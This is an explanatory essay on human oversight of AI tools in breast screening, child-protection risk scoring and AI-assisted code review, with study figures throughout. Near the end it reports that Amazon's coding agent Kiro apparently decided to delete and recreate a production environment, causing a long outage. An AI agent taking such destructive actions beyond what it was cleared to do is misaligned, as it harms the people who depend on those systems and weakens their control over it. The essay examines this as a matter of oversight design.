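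A newer study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, looked at cancers that a real AI product had missed. It tracked the eyes of 10 experienced readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as they assessed 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these images slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

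False alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On images without cancer where the AI had marked something, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI gave each mark a score out of 100, so a low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them. A reader can also inspect a marked spot and dismiss it, but has no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer.

A recent study in Milan supports the general finding. Radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

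These experiments are consistent with MASAI, because an AI system can cause radiologists to miss some cancers and still increase the total number found. Suppose there are 100 cancers and the AI misses 11, roughly the share in Lehnen and colleagues' study. If automation bias lowers the radiologist's sensitivity on those 11 from 71% to 39%, the radiologist finds about 3.5 fewer of them. The AI makes up for this if it helps the radiologist find 4 more of the other 89. A programme that also protected radiologists from the AI's misses could find those 3.5 cancers as well. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine results from different countries and systems.

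### Reading order and blinding

One way to protect radiologists is to let them form an opinion before they see the AI's. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) warns of anchoring, in which people hold on to the first information they receive. In its example, a radiologist notices a subtle sign of cancer but dismisses it because the AI has given the spot a low score. PRAIM's safety net avoids this because radiologists see the alert only after they have judged the image. MASAI's hidden marks have a similar purpose.

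But both arrangements also reveal something in advance. MASAI's radiologists saw the risk score before reading the images. Hernström and colleagues intended this to create "a beneficial bias", so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. This is sensible as long as the scores are right, but when a cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist who reads the image has a reason to be less suspicious.

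In the PRAIM study, the software rated every image, but only radiologists who used the AI-supported viewer saw its "normal" tags. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 images tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where nobody saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such images, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have led radiologists to overlook a few cancers, but the numbers are small, and the radiologists chose when to use the viewer, so the two sets of images may have differed. A programme could test this by hiding the tag on a random sample of images.

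AI can also influence radiologists who read the images before seeing its output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated images and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainees with wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. An experiment that records only how radiologists rate an image would miss these changes in management.

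ScreenTrustCAD went furthest in keeping the readings independent, since the radiologists did not see the AI's opinion at the first reading. At the consensus meeting, knowing which flags came from the AI did influence them, but towards dismissing those flags rather than accepting them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the meetings recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the one-radiologist group. About 1 in 100 of all AI-only flags therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, twice the rate for flags from a single radiologist.

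Dembrower and colleagues suspect that the radiologists in the meetings tended to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew that two human readers had already found nothing. This kept false alarms down but may have led them to miss some cancers. Researchers will know more once they have followed up the women who were not recalled after these meetings.

People can also influence each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials* that ordinary double reading is not blinded in MASAI's region, unlike in Stockholm. MASAI therefore compared AI support with double reading in which the second opinion may not have been fully independent, which could explain some of the 29% gain.

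### One model in several workflows

Like the COMPOSER study in San Diego, MASAI tested the model and the workflow together. The AI group had triage, visible risk scores, marks at the end of the reading and an instruction about the riskiest cases, while the control group had none of these.

Lehnen and colleagues' third-reader study used a version of Transpara that, according to the manufacturer, has the same algorithm as MASAI's. As a third reader it increased detection by 9.5% and added work, whereas in MASAI it increased detection by 29% and reduced work. These results don't establish that triage is the better arrangement, because the AI had less to add in the German study. The radiologists there recalled about 4.5% of women without any help from the AI, compared with 1.9% in MASAI's control group, and found more cancers to begin with. The margins of error for the two increases also overlap.

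ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to a fair comparison, because it applied several combinations of readers to the same women and the same AI output.

| Readers | Cases for consensus | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

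Replacing one radiologist with the AI saved 55,581 readings and added 868 consensus discussions. Using the AI alongside both radiologists found 8 more cancers than replacing one, but saved no readings and added another 1,030 discussions. The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls, although radiologists still made the decisions at the consensus meetings.

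Even this comparison does not account for how people would adapt. Every radiologist in the study knew that a colleague would read the same images. A radiologist who is the only human reader might take more care, or might come to rely on the AI to catch cancers they miss. The meetings also had the results of all three readers, which would not be available with only one radiologist at the first stage.

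A workflow that performs well in one place may also need adjusting in another. NHS researchers ran a silent trial of Google's AI at 12 sites, where the data differed from those of their earlier tests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the threshold for flagging a case needed recalibration.

The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, by Schiaffino and colleagues, say that the best way to implement AI in screening is unknown. They say that programmes adopting it should monitor recalls, biopsies and detection rates, and that radiologists may overrule the AI without explaining why in their report. Leaving out the reason saves time but makes it harder to review overrides as Herrmann recommends. A programme that does not record why its radiologists dismissed a flag can still count the cancers that are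 found later, but it will have trouble working out what to change.

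## Overriding a faulty risk score in child protection

Radiologists who doubt an AI system's rating can look at the mammogram again. Child protection hotline staff cannot check a risk score so directly, because it is a prediction about the next two years of a child's life. But they have information about the case that the software lacks, such as what the caller has just told them. Much of the evidence on how far this information helps them concerns the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. For more than a year, a fault made the tool display wrong scores for some families.

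### From a phone call to a decision

State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate most other reports, which concern problems like neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. This second category makes up about four fifths of all reports, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff handled these reports with the first version of the tool.

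1. A call worker takes the report, looks up the family's records and assesses the immediate danger and the longer-term risk.
2. The call worker recommends for or against an investigation.
3. The call worker runs the tool, which uses county records on matters such as earlier reports, criminal history and behavioural health.
4. For each child, one model estimates the chance of removal from home within two years, and another the chance of a further report. The software converts the estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest.
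5. A supervisor reviews the report, the recommendation and the score, and decides.

The call worker therefore forms an opinion before seeing the score, as the radiologists in the Stockholm study did, but the supervisor, who makes the final decision, does not.

If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the software labelled an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could decide against it and document the reason. More than a quarter of the children in discretionary reports fell under this rule. Supervisors overrode it for 21% of these children in Cheng and colleagues' data, which use corrected scores. An earlier study, which counted the labels staff saw, found that supervisors overrode it in 34% of cases.

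The county has since dropped the model that predicted further reports and changed the rule. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that staff no longer see a number if the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. Instead, they see the words "high-risk protocol", and the software preselects an investigation. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the software preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can change either default, and they regularly do so.

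### When the displayed score was wrong

The fault was that some of the database queries supplying the models wrongly returned zeros, so a family with several earlier reports might appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated from the right data. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart.

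Staff investigated cases with the same displayed score at different rates depending on whether the score was correct, which shows that they did not follow the display blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the "mandatory" label at about the same rate even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

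Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear correction only among the highest scores. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those that had the label by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the analysis with a statistical model that accounted for the season, the call worker and the type of allegation. The researchers confirmed that staff mostly corrected for wrong scores, but found a slight automation bias where closing a case required a supervisor's approval. Besides habit or trust, the approval rule may have contributed to this bias, because it made dismissing a wrong high score more trouble than acting on it.

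Call workers who never looked at the score would also have produced much of this pattern. Staff did pay some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the "mandatory" label, up from 58% before. But the study cannot distinguish staff who noticed that a score was wrong from staff who reached a sound judgement without it. The difference matters little for the family but more for the tool, because staff can correct hundreds of individual cases without anyone realising that the software is broken. Someone who reviewed the overrides, as Herrmann recommends, might have noticed that staff kept investigating families with low scores and long histories.

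The correct score is also only the model's estimate, so matching it does not prove that a decision was right. The outcomes of investigated cases are better evidence. Among those with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services in more than half of the cases where the displayed score was too low, and in 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them. Nobody knows how the cases that staff did not investigate would have turned out.

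### What let workers correct the score

Staff still had access to the original records, which contained the earlier reports that the faulty queries had missed. They also had the caller's account, which the models did not use. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff had experience making these decisions without a score and knew how to read the records.

That last advantage may be lost as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), which examined the same kind of hotline decisions, found that less experienced workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool existed. Ten years after the launch, a county with many new staff may have fewer people who would catch a similar fault.

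The tool displayed no explanation of its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the inputs could have helped staff notice the fault, since a zero beside "earlier reports" would have looked odd for a family they knew. The list could also have made things worse if staff had trusted it and stopped opening the original records.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed Allegheny County staff. According to a summary by the county's Department of Human Services, call workers used the details of an allegation to work out a causal story about the family, and relied on or overruled the score accordingly. How much a given score meant might depend on whether an old problem had ended or returned.

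The staff had received some training, but did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different data to find out, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Some felt pressure to follow the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also felt that the county discounted their feedback. In 2024 the county's list of future tasks still included a training module for new staff and feedback on which overrides improve or weaken decisions. Without such feedback, call workers can override the tool for years without learning whether their overrides help.

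Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, distinguish two reasons for departing from a score. Staff may rely on facts that the model lacks ("hidden predictors"), or the model may predict something other than what staff need to judge, such as long-term risk when they care about immediate safety (a "mismatched objective"). More data could help with the first problem, but the second would remain even if the model's predictions were perfect.

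### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had followed the tool and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children in discretionary reports. That gap of 20 percentage points compares with 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

The researchers then repeated their calculations with better data from the county. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for staff using it. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts of children with the "mandatory" label.

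| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| The tool alone, "mandatory" cases only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The two policies for the tool alone are hypothetical, and the county says it designed the tool to complement human decisions. The first policy would have led to investigations of about 59% of Black and white children, whereas staff investigated about 47%, so its larger gap could come partly from investigating more children. But the "mandatory" cases alone cover only about 27% of the children, and their gap is still wider than the staff's. The conclusion that discretion narrowed the tool's gap therefore seems sound.

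It is less clear that staff did better with the tool than without it, since the gap barely changed after the launch. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied much the same period, also found no significant effect on racial disparities. A gap does not prove unfairness, because one group of children may need more protection, and an investigation can help a family as well as distress it.

The new data reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and staff using it were right for 46.5%. In the second, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. Their measure treats an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again, but the investigation can affect both outcomes. It also scores staff on events they were not necessarily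 trying to predict.

### What a score changed in Colorado

The studies of Allegheny County do not show whether children were safer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; latest version February 2026) tested this in a randomised trial in a Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed reports on 4,681 children. For each household, the software randomly determined whether the team could see a risk score from 1 to 20. The score predicted removal from home. It relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation.

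Grimon and Mills used state hospital records to measure harm, which avoids judging the agency by its own decisions. They combined six outcomes associated with maltreatment, including injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into one index. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children the agency removed from home during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Access to the score also reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13.

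The evidence is promising but not overwhelming. The researchers specified the six outcomes in advance, but not the index that combines them. All six moved in the right direction, though none of the changes, including the fall in injuries (p = 0.068), was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

When the teams had the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom the teams decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm afterwards. The teams did not investigate more families or shift their investigations towards children with high scores, so they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores.

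Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Suppose a child with a score of 20 already has a caseworker, and a teacher reports the same problem as last month. Another child scores 8, but a violent relative has just moved in. A team that follows the score investigates the first child, but a team that uses it as background may investigate the second. The meeting notes fit this explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned custody or other children in the family, and used words such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in cases that teams found uncertain or discussed for a long time.

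The trial does not prove that the risk score was necessary. Any prompt to consider the family's history might have had some of the same effect, just as the nurses' calls at Duke might have helped without the deep-learning model. A third group, given a plain summary of the history instead of a score, could have shown whether the score was needed.

The law ruled out testing the algorithm alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. When they assumed realistic effects of an investigation, teams with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that teams with the score outperformed the algorithm alone. The researchers have better support for their finding that the algorithm alone would have selected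 more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

They also considered a rule like Allegheny County's. When the teams did not have the score, the children who scored 20 but whom they did not investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. An automatic investigation might have helped many of them. When the teams had the score, the figure was only 0.1, so they had already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught.

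A newer trial points to a different mechanism, in which the score shifts decisions towards high-scoring children. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Both trials found benefits, so there may be more than one helpful way to use a score.

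### Prejudice and inconsistency

When workers use their discretion, they can act on their prejudices as well as their knowledge. According to the county's own review, call workers sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases for investigation and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones before the tool was introduced. Some of these decisions may have been right, since the county judged risk by the tool's scores, but others probably depended on which worker took the call. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that senior workers were far more likely to recommend an investigation, even after accounting for the score and other features of the case.

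Overrides can also make decisions worse. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations. The resulting decisions were more racially unequal than either the algorithm's recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions.

Staff who override a score usually say they know more about the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision to match it. Their criticism is fair, but someone who was simply prejudiced against a family could make it just as convincingly.

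The main reply is that the score is biased too. It predicts whether a child will be removed from home, which officials and a judge decide, and it draws on records that are fuller for families who have had more contact with public agencies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 502* summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union, which found that the tool led to more investigations of Black families and gave higher scores to households with disabled residents. Removing discretion would therefore make decisions more consistent but not necessarily fairer. Fogliato and colleagues also found no differences in how often staff overrode the tool across racial and income groups.

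A score may also restrain people's prejudices. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children with below-median scores at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with such scores. Among teams with the score, the rates were similar. This result is based on very few children, since only 170 in the whole trial were Black. Allegheny County's summary reports that the trial found a statistically significant reduction in hospitalisation disparities, but the summary used an earlier draft. In the 2026 version, the reductions in disparities in harm are not significant, and Grimon and Mills attribute an earlier, highly significant test result to a software problem.

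In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse found that the tool reduced racial gaps in investigations and removals. Two of the tool's developers co-wrote the 2023 draft of the study. The study covers later versions of the tool than Fogliato and colleagues' work, which may explain why the results differ. The case for letting workers override the score is strongest where a county keeps checking their overrides, by comparing them between workers and between groups of families and by following up what happened to the children.

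### What families can find out

In October 2026, the county's website still described the tool as in use. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* says staff use the score when deciding whether to open an investigation, refer a family to services or offer less intrusive support.

Families have little opportunity to contest any of this. Grimon and Mills note that in Colorado, families whom the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. The full list of data that the Colorado model could draw on is public, but an agreement between the developers and the county keeps secret which items the model uses. In Allegheny County, investigators do not know a family's score, so a family under investigation could not learn it from them.

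Logan Stapleton and others also held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Participants wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. In its review, the county describes their concerns as apparently unjustified, and its list of future tasks does not include a way for families to see or dispute a score.

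Call workers can correct a score using the caller's account and the agency's records, but both may be wrong, and the family is often best placed to spot the errors. A parent might know that a criminal record belongs to someone with the same name, or that a partner listed in the household moved out years ago. Telling parents about a report before an investigation could endanger a child, but the county could disclose the score and the records behind it afterwards, so that an error does not count against the family the next time somebody calls.

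## Code review when AI writes most of the software

An AI system that writes code gives people more to check. At one software company, output per developer doubled in about a year, and the reviewers could not keep up. By contrast, a risk score at a child protection hotline leaves staff with as many cases to judge as before, because the number of calls does not depend on the county's software.

### What code review is for

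Programmers who share a large piece of software usually don't change it directly. They edit a copy and submit a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read line by line beside the old code. One or more colleagues comment, the author revises, and somebody merges the change into the shared code or rejects it. Automated tests also run, but they catch only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

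Reviewers look for faults, suggest better designs and learn about parts of the software they did not write. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) notes that programmers also keep their standards higher when they know that peers will examine their work. The evidence that review improves software is reasonably good but mostly correlational. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) cites research that links wider participation in review to fewer defects after release, and findings that the share of useful comments falls as changes get larger.

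Reviewers can read and run the code, which puts them in a better position than a caseworker with a fraud score, but they lack time.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized customer-support software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

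The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to individual developers' use of AI. The rest of the increase happened across all developers at about the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

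Across the company, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning one with a comment written by a person, fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from 19% to 84%.

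The last two columns of the table apply the percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests, because percentages alone don't show how much code went unexamined.

| What people did | Share before | Share at the end | Number before | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approved silently | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
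| Total | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, so they were still making an effort. But the number of pull requests without any human comment quadrupled, from 61 to 245, and the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention to divide among a growing number of pull requests.

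A careful reviewer may approve a change without comment because it is small and correct, or because an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious problems.

Careful review also stayed slow. Among merged pull requests with a substantive review, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, more than 114 hours at the peak and more than 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026, but only because more code was merged without substantive review.

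Similar evidence comes from people who review code by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out whole tasks by themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval rates for code by human authors fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have become complacent or learned which changes were safe, and counts of approvals and comments can't show which.

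The trend is more encouraging in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. Both trends can be real if more projects require review while each reviewer looks less closely. Reviewers are also often not independent. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had told the agent to write it.

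### Why reverts and follow-up fixes are weak evidence

Less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality at the company with the doubling target. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but say it can't rule out slower damage.

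A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of patching it. Counting the author's follow-up fixes within two weeks misses faults that surface after three months and repairs made by colleagues. Neither measure covers code that works but is needlessly complicated, which makes every later change harder.

The share of reverts can also fall while users encounter more faults. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes and undoes 20 of them, or 2%. A year later it merges 3,100 and undoes 50. The share has dropped to 1.6%, but the number of bad changes has more than doubled. Something like this happened at the company, where reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

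Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that AI introduced. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they could not tell which. The company could find out more by counting outages and tracing each one to the change that caused it. It could also ask experienced developers to re-review a random sample of silently approved changes, much as the Danish Business Authority could sample the documents that its signature detector accepts.

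### What developers find helpful

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and 2,590 responses to a survey in July and August 2026. Only 9% of the people contacted responded, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

Among developers who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Many said they more often saw oversized pull requests, felt pressure to hurry and reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. About half (49%) said they more often met authors who could not explain their own changes, while 26% disagreed. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". But pull request descriptions lacked necessary context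 less often than before, probably because AI writes them.

Most respondents had used AI to help them review code; 78% said it made their reviews better and 68% said it made them faster. Yet people who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with reviews than those who hadn't. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, rather than that AI adds to their workload. But the survey doesn't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of volume, and a growing number of reviews can cancel out the time saved on each one.

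The survey also asked which other changes to organisation and workflow had helped most, and respondents could choose two.

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own code before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intention behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
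| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Code must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The company blocks oversized or overly complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
| Teams hold meetings or send messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

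The most popular strategies reduce the work in each review by returning some of it to the author, who knows best what the change is supposed to do. Adding people or hours scored much lower, although nearly a third of respondents had seen their company try it. Training may deserve a higher rank, because a strategy that few people had tried was unlikely to score highly. These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any strategy led reviewers to catch more faults.

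They recommend that authors go through rounds of AI review before another person reviews the code. This makes sense even if the AI is only moderately good, because the author deals with its false alarms before the code reaches the human reviewer. It works less well if authors pass the AI's comments, unread, to the agent that wrote the code. Some interviewees already had colleagues who only relayed messages between a reviewer and an agent.

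### How well AI reviews code

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on real bugs. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and found the pull request that had introduced each one. They gave the AI the code as it stood at the time, without saying that it contained a bug. They counted a review as successful if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug.

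The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of 1,000 bugs, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Results were up to 25.5% worse on code from two large private repositories, which is closer to the code most companies would use AI to review. Reviewing such code more often requires knowledge of the project that isn't in the changed lines. The AI also did worse on large, mixed changes, and sometimes relied on a misleading description or comment instead of checking the code.

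The best system caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before the merge and 64.2% of those that got past review and were found only later. The second result is a strong argument for adding AI to human review. But the system missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so replacing the people would let some of those through. These figures do not show whether AI or people are better overall, because the researchers chose the bugs by whether and when people had found them.

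The test also doesn't measure how many false alarms the AI raises, only how many bugs it catches, and the formula for a check needs both. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments drew their attention to the places it mentioned. Current models are probably better than the one in that study, but a long list of small points can still distract a reviewer from a serious fault elsewhere.

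### Two accounts of the outages at Amazon

In December 2025 an outage affected a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

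Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customer had asked about it. It denied that a second event had affected AWS. It also confirmed that it had introduced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which are the ones customers use.

The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. If Kiro did delete the environment, it could do so only because somebody had given it, or the engineer using it, too much access. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary program with the same access could have done the same damage. But limiting an agent's access is a basic part of envelopment, and it matters more when the agent acts without waiting for approval.

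*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact.

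Amazon denied introducing any such rule. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) also reports the denial.

The public evidence does not settle whether the sign-off rule existed, but Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks in some form. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems* cites a Business Insider report of temporary measures that would add "controlled friction" to changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the number of systems covered at about 335, including those for orders and payments. Amazon could have slowed down all changes to its most important systems without having a special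 rule for AI.

A rule about critical systems would also be the better design, because it directs senior engineers' attention to the places where a fault would do the most harm. Where AI helps to write nearly all code, a rule about AI-assisted changes would send almost everything that junior engineers write to a few senior ones, who would soon be approving it without comment. Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the wiki incident, because the AI's mistake was in its advice, not in code that a reviewer could have read.

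### Should people have to review code at all?

Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, require human review of every pull request. By contrast, the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and OpenAI has also built software with little or no human involvement.

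One reason to require human review is that AI reviewers still miss some faults, especially those that take knowledge of the wider project to spot. Debian and OWASP also cite security and the need for a person to take responsibility. An attacker who finds a way to get a malicious change past one AI reviewer could reuse it against every project that relies on that reviewer. People who never read the code also gradually lose their understanding of it, which they will need when something breaks that the AI can't fix. One interviewee hesitated to let a review agent run by itself because reviewing was the main way to follow what was happening in the product.

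A reviewer can satisfy such a requirement by approving code without reviewing it. More than half of the human reviews at the company with the doubling target were silent approvals even before the surge. If nobody has time to read the code, mandatory approval adds delay and creates a false impression of safety.

Meta provides the best evidence for merging some code without human review. Adams and colleagues describe RADAR, a system that automatically reviews and merges low-risk changes. An AI-written change goes through roughly these steps.

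1. The software identifies which automated task produced the change. If changes from that task have caused a production incident in the past 60 days, a person has to review it.
2. A machine-learning model ranks the change by its risk of causing an incident. Changes from approved tasks must be in the safest half, and those from other tasks in the safest fifth.
3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must class every part of the change as a safe type, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
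4. If the change also passes the automated checks, the software merges it.

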